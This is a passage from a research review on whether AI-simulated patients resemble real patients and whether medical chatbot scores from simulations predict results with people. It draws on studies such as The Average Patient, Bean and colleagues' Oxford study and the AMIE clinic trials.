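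Some scores were higher with the other simulator than with PatientSim, and others were lower. MoBayes with Llama-4-Scout rose from 56 percent with PatientSim to 80 percent with the other simulator, while MoBayes with GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60 to 50. Among the ordinary models, Llama-4-Maverick fell from 56 to 46 and Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 48 to 60.

Each simulator had its own set of 50 cases, so the patients' illnesses changed along with their manner. Chance could account for a change of up to about 20 points in a single system's score. The results give reason to suspect that the choice of simulator matters, but they don't show how much.

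The choice of measure also affects whether the other simulator appears easier than PatientSim, harder or about the same. According to the published scores, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 39 of 50 patients with PatientSim and got 25 right. With the other simulator, it diagnosed 25 and got 19 right. Its accuracy among the patients it diagnosed therefore rose from 64 to 76 percent, while its accuracy among all patients fell from 50 to 38 percent. Its score on the headline measure hardly changed, going from 60 to 58 percent, apparently because that measure also credits the best guess a system lists when it declines to diagnose.

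## Do simulated patients behave like people?

The choice of simulator can change a medical chatbot's score, so it matters which simulated patients, if any, resemble the people who will use the chatbot. There is fairly good evidence that a single transcript can look real to a reader, mixed evidence that simulated patients answer questions much as people do, and poor evidence that they differ from one another as much as real patients do.

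### Can readers tell?

Clinicians usually find simulated patients fairly realistic. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) produced 60 conversations about a chronic cough or diabetes, with older GPT models playing the patient. A physician played the doctor in 48 of them and GPT-4 Turbo in the other 12. Three physicians rated how closely each dialogue resembled a real consultation. The average was 4.7 out of 6, where 5 meant a very good approximation of a real conversation, with flaws that are easy to overlook.

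The raters were the study's own investigators, and two of them had played the doctor. The reproducibility of a single physician's overall rating was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Cook and colleagues suspect that the patient's performance varied when they repeated a case, but they could not separate this from inconsistency in the raters.

The physicians' complaints are more useful than their scores. They described the patient as wordy or using odd vocabulary in 52 percent of the ratings, too agreeable in 31 percent, and too easily persuaded in 19 percent. In 18 percent, they noted that jargon and badly worded questions did not confuse or offend the patient. This last fault matters most in a test of medical AI. If a system asks the woman with the embolism about "haemoptysis" and she calmly says no, the system gets its answer, but many real patients would have to ask what the word means.

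Realism ratings are also a poor measure of whether the patient is playing its assigned persona. The raters recognised one patient's money worries in 47 of 48 ratings, but another patient's wish to avoid tests in only 20 of 48. Yet the two patients got almost the same score for authenticity, 4.9 and 4.7. Language models are poor substitutes for the physicians as raters. GPT-4 Turbo rated the conversations 5.6 for being humanlike, a point higher than the physicians did.

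In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations* (2025), Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5 play a parent or teenager and another play the doctor in four scenarios from a practice OSCE in children's medicine. Three paediatricians and three patient volunteers read one conversation per scenario, and agreed that the patient was authentic in 16 of 24 ratings. The volunteers agreed in 10 of their 12 ratings and the paediatricians in 6 of theirs. Raters found the patient repetitive and over-eager. In one scenario, a teenager who has harmed herself gives a full account, including her regret, as soon as the doctor asks what happened. The paediatricians also thought the patients changed their minds too readily.

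Other ratings vary. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Patient Agents for Interactive Clinical Skills Training with Automated Feedback* (2025), experts rated a simulated OSCE patient's conversation 4.78 out of 5. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), one clinician rated the simulated patients slightly realistic, four rated them moderately realistic and one rated them very realistic. One of these patients described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. Each session could seem natural on its own, so a realism rating would not reveal the contradiction.

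A stricter test is to mix simulated patients with human ones and ask readers to tell them apart. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, showed 50 psychology students ten dialogues with a human patient and ten in which GPT-4o answered the same doctor's questions. The students recognised only 42 percent of the simulated patients, partly because they tended to label dialogues as human. Without help, they labelled 78 percent of the human dialogues and 68 percent of the simulated ones as human.

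Students who read a short hint recognised 52 percent of the simulated patients, compared with 32 percent for those who did not. The hint was that a computer tends to be more formal, avoids "um" and "ah", repeats fewer words and may give longer answers. The result therefore depends on what the judges know to look for, and these judges were psychology students, who have little experience of consultations. Doctors played the "human patients", so even a perfect imitation would have matched doctors' idea of a patient.

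The main limitation is that a single transcript can't show whether simulated patients, as a group, behave like real ones. More expert judges would not remove this limitation, which also applies to the 55 percent that Matos and colleagues' readers scored when they tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The woman with the embolism might answer every question promptly and precisely, and no reader would find this odd, because some patients do. But if all 500 patients in a test do it, the test has left out everyone who rambles, forgets or holds back. Readers who have not seen the case file also can't tell whether a convincing patient has contradicted it. And a developer could probably fool more readers by adding a few "ums", which would not make the patient a better test of diagnosis.

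### How simulated patients answer

In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues measured the differences instead of asking readers for an impression. They used 21 consultations about respiratory complaints from the same collection of acted interviews, with 1,095 questions and replies. Annotators turned each consultation into a case file, and ten models then played the patient and answered the original doctor's questions in order. Every patient was asked the same questions, so the doctor's behavior can't explain differences in the replies.

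| Measure | Patient actors | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 12.9 | 11.8 to 89.7 |
| Similarity of reply to the question (1 = identical) | 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Interjections such as "um" and "oh" per reply | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Emotionally neutral replies | 69% | about 51% on average |
| Vocabulary | More repetitive | More varied in every model |

Most models' replies were about equally close to the actors' in content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the closest, and only Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, was clearly worse. The researchers measured this by converting each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Two replies that differ only in a "no" can score as very similar on such measures, so they can't replace a fidelity audit.

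All ten models kept closer to the question than the actors did. Some of this may be echoing, since physicians in Cook's study often noticed the simulated patient repeating the question in its answer. The models may also drift off the subject less. A real patient who is asked about her breathing might start talking about a recent flight, and the doctor would learn something without having asked about it. If a simulated patient never does this, the test favours systems that work through a long list of specific questions.

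Reply length varied most between models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave replies about as long as the actors', while Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used around three times as many words. Longer replies can include more facts that nobody asked for. The published prompt specified conversational language but set no length limit. A one-sentence limit like CRAFT-MD's would probably have removed much of this difference.

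The simulated patients also expressed more fear, sadness and disgust than the actors, according to a separate program that assigned an emotion to each reply. The program may have labeled some replies by their subject matter rather than the feeling they expressed. It labeled 13.5 percent of the actors' replies as disgust, possibly because patients with a bad cough have to describe their phlegm. Subject matter doesn't explain the extra fear as easily, since the actors and the simulated patients were answering the same questions about the same illnesses.

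No model was closest to the actors on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was closest overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 better reproduced how often people repeat words. For testing medical AI, missing interjections matter less than how long replies are and how closely they stick to the question, because length and focus affect how many facts the AI learns. The researchers did not check their measures against human judgment. The actors were again doctors, who know what a doctor needs to hear, so the gap between these models and real patients could well be larger than the one measured.

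Simulated patients with depression move past their problems faster than people do, which could mislead a test more seriously. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 combinations of model and simulation method with acted and crowd-sourced conversations about depression. On average, people wrote 18 words per message and the simulated patients wrote between 64 and 319. After 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the people were still describing their problems in a stuck, repetitive way. The simulated patients began moving on to reflection and new insights by about the third turn and were sending more positive messages by the fourth.

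A chatbot that offers therapy could therefore appear to help these patients when they would have cheered up regardless of what it said. Hoang and colleagues also asked 20 mental health professionals which of two simulated patients was more like a real one. The majority agreed with the benchmark's ranking in 92 percent of comparisons, although every comparison was between simulators at least four places apart in that ranking. Larger models were not reliably more lifelike, and the simulation method mattered more than the choice of model.

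### Customers who are too easy to serve

The largest direct comparison with people comes from customer service, not medicine. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as changing a flight. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer. The same AI agent served the customers throughout.

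The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people, and tended to give more specific information. Short messages made up 29 percent of people's turns and 1 percent of GPT-4o's, and polite messages made up 15 percent of people's turns and 49 percent of GPT-4o's. A person might say they need help with a return, while a simulator would give a full name, an email address and an order number. People also complained when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulators more often suggested another approach.

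The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to the simulators being cooperative and informative. This is plausible, but they did not vary these traits separately, so it is unclear which made the tasks easier.

The researchers also combined their measures of behaviour, task success and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. In a small experiment, the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to correct the differences between its behaviour and people's. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other developers had trained to imitate users or characters did no better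 than the best general-purpose models.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. A customer usually knows the order number, but a patient may not know which symptoms matter. Medical simulators often have strict disclosure rules, which may make them less forthcoming than people. Politeness and patience are more likely to extend to simulated patients, since clinicians have noticed the same agreeableness in them. The human customers were also playing a role, and might have been less patient with a real refund at stake.

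### The average patient

Simulated patients could each be believable and still be too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests this with questionnaires, because large surveys record how thousands of people answered each item. The main questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which measures how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27.

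People with the same total score can have very different symptoms. Suppose one person has six symptoms nearly every day (3 points each) and none of the other three, and another has all nine on more than half the days (2 points each). Both score 18. To measure how much they differ, the researchers add up the differences item by item. Six items differ by 1 and three differ by 2, which gives 12. The researchers compare only people with equal totals so that differences in overall severity don't count as variety.

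The researchers gave 17 models eight questionnaires covering depression, anxiety, general distress, physical symptoms, obsessive-compulsive symptoms, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. In the main runs, a one-line persona named the condition and its severity, for example "moderately severe depression". Each model answered 50 times for each severity, and again with a warning that questionnaires can detect exaggeration. The researchers compared the answers with those of real respondents who had the same total scores, including 41,714 American adults for the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

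Real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients, depending on the model and the questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" to at most 4.5 percent of items, while people did so for 10 to 15 percent. Excluding the item on suicidal thoughts, at least 99 percent of the simulated patients had every symptom of depression, compared with roughly half of people with the same totals. The pattern was similar on most of the other questionnaires. On the lists of physical and obsessive-compulsive symptoms, the models did leave out some symptoms, but these tended to be atypical. For example, 21 percent of the simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76 percent of people with the same totals.

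The researchers checked whether people who imitate an illness also overdo it in this way, using data from a study in which uninjured students pretended to be injured to get lower tuition fees. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. No model playing an injured student exceeded 0.37. Only 39 students pretended, but the difference is large, and it suggests that people given very little information can still produce a believable mixture of symptoms.

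### The information budget

The researchers explain the lack of variety with an upper limit, which they call an information budget:

H(answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer to item *k*, given the persona)

H is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, where *n* bits correspond to 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. The sum is over all questionnaire items. In words, simulated patients can differ only because they have different personas or the model's answers to the same persona vary at random.

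A one-line persona that names one of four severities adds at most 2 bits of variation to a simulated patient's answers. The random variation in those answers is also small. Each item has four possible answers and could add up to 2 bits, but the models averaged between 0.29 and 0.73. Over nine items, that is equivalent to 6 to 97 equally likely sets of answers per persona, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for real respondents with the same total scores.

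The formula does not explain why each answer varies so little. The researchers suggest that the model gives every symptom the level typical of the condition and severity it has been told to play. A model playing "moderate" depression would answer "more than half the days" to nearly every item, for a total of about 18. The median total for that persona was 17. When the researchers asked about one item at a time, the model's most likely answer matched the stated severity for 63 to 85 percent of items.

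According to the formula, a developer can increase variety by adding randomness to the answers or information to the persona. However, randomness alone does not reproduce the variety of real patients, in whom some symptoms tend to occur together. When the researchers added enough random noise to make the models as varied as people, these patterns almost disappeared.

Adding information helps only if it affects the symptoms. The table shows how much seven of the models varied with different instructions, as a share of the variation among real respondents with the same totals.

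| Information given to the model | Variation (median) |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 16% |
| Severity and a short biography | 23% |
| Severity and a reminder that people differ | 29% |
| Target total instead of severity | 35% |
| 400 published client descriptions, one per patient | 39% |
| 12 published personas written with psychologists | 41% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% |

The 400 client descriptions contain up to 8.6 bits of information, enough to make every patient different, but much of it had no effect on the answers. The model evidently can't infer from a patient's job and family troubles which symptoms to leave out. Larger models and extra reasoning did not solve the problem. None of the 52 configurations the researchers tried exceeded 57 percent.

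### Symptoms the patient does not have

Filling in a questionnaire is different from talking to a doctor, so the researchers also interviewed simulated patients, asking them nine fixed questions about depression. Other models then rated the symptoms from the transcripts. When the persona specified only the severity of depression, these models found all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in at least 97.5 percent of interviews. Five graduate students who rated a sample of the transcripts found the same uniformity.

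This makes it impossible to test whether an interviewing system recognises that a symptom is absent. A useless system that reported every symptom in every patient would be right almost every time, and nobody could distinguish it from a good one. When the researchers instead gave the simulated patients symptom profiles from real survey respondents, nearly 19 percent of the symptoms were absent. The useless system would then have been correct on about 81 percent of symptoms, while the researchers' own interviewer and rater were correct on about 96 to 98 percent.

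Using real profiles is also the best remedy the researchers found for the lack of variety. The model receives a real person's nine answers as private background and only has to put them into words. This preserved between half and two thirds of the variation in the original profiles. Some variation was lost because the simulated patients overstated mild symptoms. When a profile listed a symptom on "several days", the graduate students rated it as more frequent in 75 percent of cases and the model rater in 91 percent. Profiles from a statistical model fitted to survey data worked about as well in the interviews, and can replace real answers where privacy rules prevent their use.

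These results come from psychiatry, mostly from personas with little detail. The woman with the embolism is better specified, since her file already specifies that she has no fever or cough. For patients like her, the risk lies in the details the model has to fill in. If a developer has a language model write 100 embolism cases, or lets the simulated patient improvise answers to unscripted questions, the result may be 100 versions of the typical embolism patient. Basing case files on individual records should help here too, because the files then contain each patient's own mix of present and absent symptoms, provided someone recorded the absent ones.

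### Typical or only controlled?

Simulated patients may not need to be typical of real patients, as long as they are controlled. Patient actors in an OSCE aren't a representative sample of patients either, but examiners value them because every candidate meets the same case. Medical students seem to think similarly. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 students and then ran design workshops with them. The students judged realism by whether the simulation suited what they were practising, and they wanted clear rules about when the patient reveals information. One complained that human actors "answer too easily or become deliberately vague". This is a small study of training, but the idea of judging realism by purpose applies to testing too.

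The reply is sound when the test is narrow and the case includes the information it requires. A developer can check whether a new version of a chatbot still asks about contraceptive pills, or still sends a patient with crushing chest pain to hospital, even if the simulated patient is unusually polite. The reply also holds for experiments that change only one feature of the patient, if the conclusion is only about that feature. For comparisons between systems, it holds only if the patient's odd habits don't favour one of them. For example, a patient who always gives short, exact answers may favour a system that asks questions in quick succession over one that gives people time to talk.

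Even when a test repeats the same patient, the developer has to check that the patient matches its label and doesn't show symptoms it isn't supposed to have. In *The Average Patient*, models playing mild to moderately severe depression scored above the range for the stated severity in 61 to 100 percent of responses. In the interviews, which also included severe depression, the interviewing system placed only 20 to 26 percent of the patients with a severity label in the stated range, compared with 42 to 61 percent of those with real profiles. Among the patients with a severity label, almost all those it placed correctly were labelled severe, because it rated nearly all the others above their range. A developer who assumed the labels were correct would have blamed the system for much of the patients' exaggeration.

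Simulated patients have to vary as real users do when a claim depends on how often something happens among real patients. A set of near-identical simulated patients can't show what share of users a chatbot would send to hospital unnecessarily, or how often it would miss an unusual form of a disease. Simulated patients who understand all jargon and accept all advice can't show how many people would misunderstand the chatbot or ignore it. Even if the simulated patients vary as users do, separate evidence is needed to show whether the test results carry over to people.

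## Do scores with simulated patients predict scores with people?

Simulated patients differ from people in measurable ways, but those differences may or may not change a medical chatbot's score. The only way to measure predictive validity is to test the same chatbot with both and compare the scores.

### What a fair comparison requires

Developers who rely on simulated patients usually assume that a system that interviews them well should also interview patient actors well, and that a system that interviews actors well should also interview real patients well. Either assumption can be wrong. Actors misread questions and forget parts of the script. Real patients have no script, and some want to discuss something other than the problem they booked the appointment for.

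To test whether scores with simulated patients predict scores with actors, researchers need to run the same system on the same cases with both kinds of patient. They should also keep the medium and the grader the same. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from typing instead of talking, or from a stricter grader.

Testing several systems helps, because simulated patients can produce scores that are too high or too low but still rank the systems correctly. Suppose three chatbots score 80, 70 and 60 percent with simulated patients, and 55, 45 and 35 percent with actors. The simulated scores are 25 points too high, so they would mislead anyone deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release, but a developer could still use them to pick the best of the three. Three systems are too few to show that simulated patients rank chatbots reliably, though, since two unrelated rankings of three would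 match one time in six.

The step from actors to real patients is harder to test, because researchers can't give a second patient the same real illness. Instead, once a real patient has talked to the system and the diagnosis is known, researchers could write up the case and have an actor and a simulated patient each play it for the same system. They would need the doctor's notes as well as the chat transcript, because a case file based on the transcript alone would contain only what the system asked about.

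Few published studies use even the simpler design. Developers of simulated patients mostly check other things, such as how realistic people find them (Mansouri and colleagues, for VeriSim) or how the wording of their replies compares with that of actors (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues). Zhou and colleagues tested one AI agent with both human and simulated customers, but in customer service. The closest study in medicine comes from a group led from the University of Oxford.

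### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024. Each participant read a scenario about an illness and decided what to do, as if it were happening to them at home. The ten scenarios included gallstones, a common cold and a pulmonary embolism. Each described the person's symptoms, everyday life and medical history, with more detail than the decision required.

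Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers. In each answer, participants gave a course of action and the medical conditions that were their reasons for choosing it. The conditions counted as correct if any of them matched the doctors' list.

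| Who answered | Correct course of action | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People consulting the models | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

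The conversations lost information in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of their conversations with people, compared with 95 percent when given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with a message that left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

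Omitting one detail could change the advice. Two participants had a scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More was lost between the models' replies and people's answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of the suggestions were correct. People had to choose among them without knowing which were right, and 39 percent of the conditions they listed were correct, which was hardly better than the models' rate.

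### What the simulated users got right

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, which they had not preregistered. GPT-4o received a scenario and the same two questions, opened a conversation with one of the three chatbots, and answered when it was ready. They ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

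The simulated users scored at least 13 points higher than people on the course of action and at least 26 points higher on conditions. Accuracy on conditions was 34 points lower with simulated users than with the models alone, compared with at least 60 points lower with people. Accuracy on the course of action did not fall with simulated users. A developer who ran only the simulation would have learned that conversation loses information, but would have badly underestimated how much.

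The researchers also checked whether simulated users and people found the same scenarios difficult. For each chatbot, they fitted a straight line through the ten scenarios:

accuracy with people = *a* + *b* × accuracy with simulated users

The slope *b* is how many points people's accuracy rises for each extra point of simulated accuracy. If the simulated users had matched people exactly, the slope would have been 1. A slope of 0 means simulated accuracy did not predict people's accuracy.

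| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

If the margins are 95 percent confidence intervals, as they seem to be, all six slopes are clearly below 1. For conditions, the simulated scores did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. A weak relationship could still exist, because the margins are wide and chance variation over only ten runs would flatten a slope somewhat.

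The slopes for the course of action are more favourable than they look. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated users were right or wrong all ten times, so the slope is roughly the difference in people's accuracy between the scenarios that simulated users always passed and those they always failed. For GPT-4o, that difference was about 33 points, which would be useful to a developer looking for weak spots. But the estimate is based on only ten scenarios, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 58 points.

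The all-or-nothing results are unlike people's. If ten people each had a 43 percent chance of choosing correctly, the average in the study, all ten would be right or all ten wrong in about one of every 260 groups. Real scenarios vary in difficulty, so this would happen more often, but still far less often than 26 times in 30. *The Average Patient* found the same uniformity in questionnaire answers, and here it extends to the outcome of the consultation.

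It also means that the 300 conversations provide much less information than 300 independent ones would. The published margin for the simulated users' 57.3 percent is 5.6 points, calculated as if every conversation were independent. When ten runs nearly always give the same answer, they provide little more information than one. With 30 independent results instead of 300, the margin would be about 18 points.

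Scores on written exam questions were no better at predicting scores with people. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

### How far the result reaches

The three chatbots and the model that played the users all date from 2024. Current chatbots may be better at asking users for details they have left out, which would raise people's scores and could narrow the gap. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

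The simulated users also had a very basic prompt. Bean and colleagues adapted it from the CRAFT-MD prompt, but asked for reasonably short messages instead of single sentences. They dropped the rule that the patient reveals only what it is asked about, which would make little sense for a user who opens the conversation. They gave the user no persona, so nothing in the prompt made the user forget a symptom, misjudge its importance or distrust the chatbot. Half of the people in the sample of 30 left out something important at the start, and a simulated user with a poor memory or low health literacy might have done the same.

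The study is therefore evidence against this simulator and others like it, but it doesn't show that a better one would fail. Still, the prompt came from one of the best-known tests in the field, and the developers of more elaborate simulated patients have mostly published realism ratings and fidelity audits, which don't measure whether scores with those patients predict scores with people.

Another problem is that the simulated user made the final decision. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge, and GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7 percent of the time when given the scenarios directly. Some of the simulated users' success may therefore have come from GPT-4o's medical knowledge instead of the chatbot's advice. The human experiment had a control group without a chatbot. A matching group of simulated users would have shown how much the consultation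 contributed.

The scoring may also have favoured the simulation. The question was to list all relevant conditions, and one match was enough to count as correct. People listed 1.33 conditions on average. A language model given the same question might well list more, and so score higher without a better consultation.

For tests of diagnostic interviewing, the main limitation is that people steered these conversations. They decided what to mention, what to ask and when to stop, and the score depended on their final answer. In CRAFT-MD and most similar tests, the AI asks the questions and gives the diagnosis. It can ask about a symptom the patient leaves out, and its score does not fall if the patient ignores a correct suggestion. The gap between simulated patients and people could therefore be much smaller when the AI leads the interview. The fairest comparison would be how often each chatbot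 mentioned a relevant condition to simulated patients and to people, because that measures the chatbot's side of the conversation.

That argument does not help a developer whose chatbot the public will use in the way Bean and colleagues studied. If the chatbot suggests an embolism but the woman decides she has pulled a muscle, she stays at home even though the diagnosis in the transcript is correct.

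Finally, the participants were not ill. Real patients should find it easier to answer questions because they don't have to remember a written description of their symptoms. But fear and pain may make it harder, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the stress of a real emergency. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of how chatbots communicate with patients, also used online participants acting out scenarios, and notes that they have less at stake and may react less emotionally. Results from such participants are closer to real use than results from simulated patients, but whether they hold for real patients remains untested.

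### Students who interviewed both kinds of patient

A trial from Japan used the same cases with simulated and human patients, but the interviewers were medical students instead of an AI. Yanagita and Uehara (2026) had 48 fifth-year students at Chiba University Hospital interview patients in a depression case and an appendicitis case. Every student did both cases with GPT-4o as the patient and both with a physician playing the patient, at least three days apart and in random order. Two specialists scored the interviews using items from a standard form for assessing trainees.

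The students scored 22.7 on average with the simulated patient and 23.9 with the human one. The difference of 1.24 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Students also got higher marks for history taking and overall clinical competence with the human patient. They were about equally satisfied with both, and reported engaging more actively in history taking with the simulated patient.

Both the patient and the medium changed, so the difference doesn't show that the simulated patient was harder to interview. The students typed to GPT-4o but met the physician in person, where they could see a wince or hear a hesitation. Yanagita and Uehara suggest that the text format and the missing nonverbal cues may explain the difference. The format could also have affected the marking, since markers can judge eye contact and tone of voice from a video but not from a chat log. Having a physician type in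 the same chat window would have separated the effect of the patient from the effect of the medium. This problem matters less for tests of text-based chatbots, where actors and simulated patients can use the same interface.

The average difference is also less informative than whether the same students did well with both patients. The trial's published figures allow a rough estimate of this. If each student has two scores with standard deviation *s*, and the correlation between them is *r*, then:

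variance of the differences = 2*s*²(1 − *r*)

The reported test statistic of 3.7 implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 2.3 (1.24 × √48 / 3.7) and a variance of about 5.4. With *s* = 1.7 in both conditions, 2*s*² is 5.8. The correlation is therefore only about 0.07, though because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 0.15.

If this reconstruction is right, students' scores with the simulated patient barely predicted their scores with the human one. There may have been little to predict, because the students were all at the same stage of training and scored within a narrow range. Two cases are also few for measuring anyone's skill; the 1991 study of patient actors described at the start of this report used 19 consultations per doctor. Students who interviewed two different physicians might have shown a low correlation as well, and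 without that baseline it is unclear how much of the mismatch is due to the language model. The sample of 48 students is also small enough that the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35.

The students scored lower with simulated patients than with people, while the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested produced better results with simulated users. Developers can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed number of points, because its size and direction depend on who is interviewing and what is being scored.

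### AMIE with actors

Google's diagnostic system AMIE has been used with all three kinds of patient, so research on it comes closest to showing whether scores with one kind predict scores with the next. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how simulated patients helped to train the first version. One language model played the patient, the doctor, a moderator and a critic who told the doctor how to improve. The researchers trained AMIE only on the conversations in which the doctor reached the correct diagnosis.

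In a later OSCE-style test, actors in Canada and India played 159 scenarios by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, without being told which was which. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

AMIE's advantage came from interpreting information better than the doctors, though it gathered information only about as well as they did. When the researchers gave it the transcripts of the doctors' consultations, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own consultations. AMIE could therefore interview actors competently after training with simulated patients, but the study can't show how much the training contributed to this.

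In the paper's *Peer Review File*, a referee questioned how lifelike the training conversations were, because they were much shorter than transcripts of real consultations, and worried that this could mislead the system. The researchers replied that the real consultations took place in person, where people talk more, and that doctors and actors in the OSCE averaged 20 turns, in line with the simulated conversations. However, the OSCE consultations had a 20-minute limit, so this similarity between simulated patients and actors may not extend to real patients typing at their own pace.

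Another referee doubted that actors could represent real patients' priorities, and pointed out that many patients struggle to write messages, give a clear history or answer in the order a doctor expects. The researchers had tested something similar with simulated patients. AMIE could handle many personalities but diagnosed patients less accurately when they had low English literacy. At first the researchers reported this only in their reply to the referee, who then made including it in the paper a condition of recommending publication.

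Researchers could check this finding by recruiting people with limited English, giving them the same scenarios and seeing whether accuracy falls by a similar amount. The clinic study that followed could not do this, because it admitted only patients whose medical record listed English as their primary language.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Patients with urgent appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The researchers posted a preprint in March 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced the journal version on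 8 October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

Accounts of the study give three different numbers of patients because 114 people began the chat, 100 completed it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment. The preprint's summary leads with the 100 who completed the chat, while the diagnostic results in both versions cover the 98 who also attended. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives 114 as the number enrolled.

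The accuracy figures differ because they count different numbers of suggestions. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis, exactly or very closely, in 55 of 98 cases (56 percent). One of its first three did so in 73 cases (about 75 percent), and one of its first seven in 88 (90 percent). The preprint's summary gives the 90 and 75 percent figures. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports figures from the journal version that agree with the preprint, with "more than half" for the first suggestion and 75 percent for the top three.

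Doctors called AMIE helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 questionnaires, which is also 75 percent. The preprint counts 60 questionnaires, but the 44 exclude 16 from doctors who had not had a chance to read AMIE's output.

The number of corrections by the supervising physicians seems to have changed between the preprint and the journal version. The preprint describes three times when a supervisor clarified or corrected something. According to Hits Radio, the journal version has one invented statement and five conversations in which clinical information was added, while Live Well News gives a total of up to six. The researchers may have counted minor additions that the preprint left out. Neither version reports a conversation stopped for safety reasons, though a doctor later rated one as "somewhat harmful" because AMIE's mention of a possible cancer had made the patient anxious.

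AMIE's accuracy figures may be too high. Three physicians determined each final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the record mostly reflected a clinician's judgement, and the patient's doctor had usually been sent AMIE's suggestions before the visit. If those suggestions influenced the doctor, the final diagnosis would match them more often than it should. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test, but this could also be because simple complaints need fewer tests.

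Blinded physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and those of the patients' doctors as similar in quality, but preferred the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. In the OSCE, AMIE had clearly beaten doctors. The difference is weak evidence that testing with actors inflates AMIE's scores, because the doctors in the clinic could examine their patients and many had read AMIE's transcript first.

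The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and participants tended to be younger than its other urgent patients. They had to use a computer rather than a phone, and could not be pregnant or seeking help for a mental health problem. Staff had already ruled out emergencies, so a breathless woman with chest pain would probably have gone to hospital without using AMIE.

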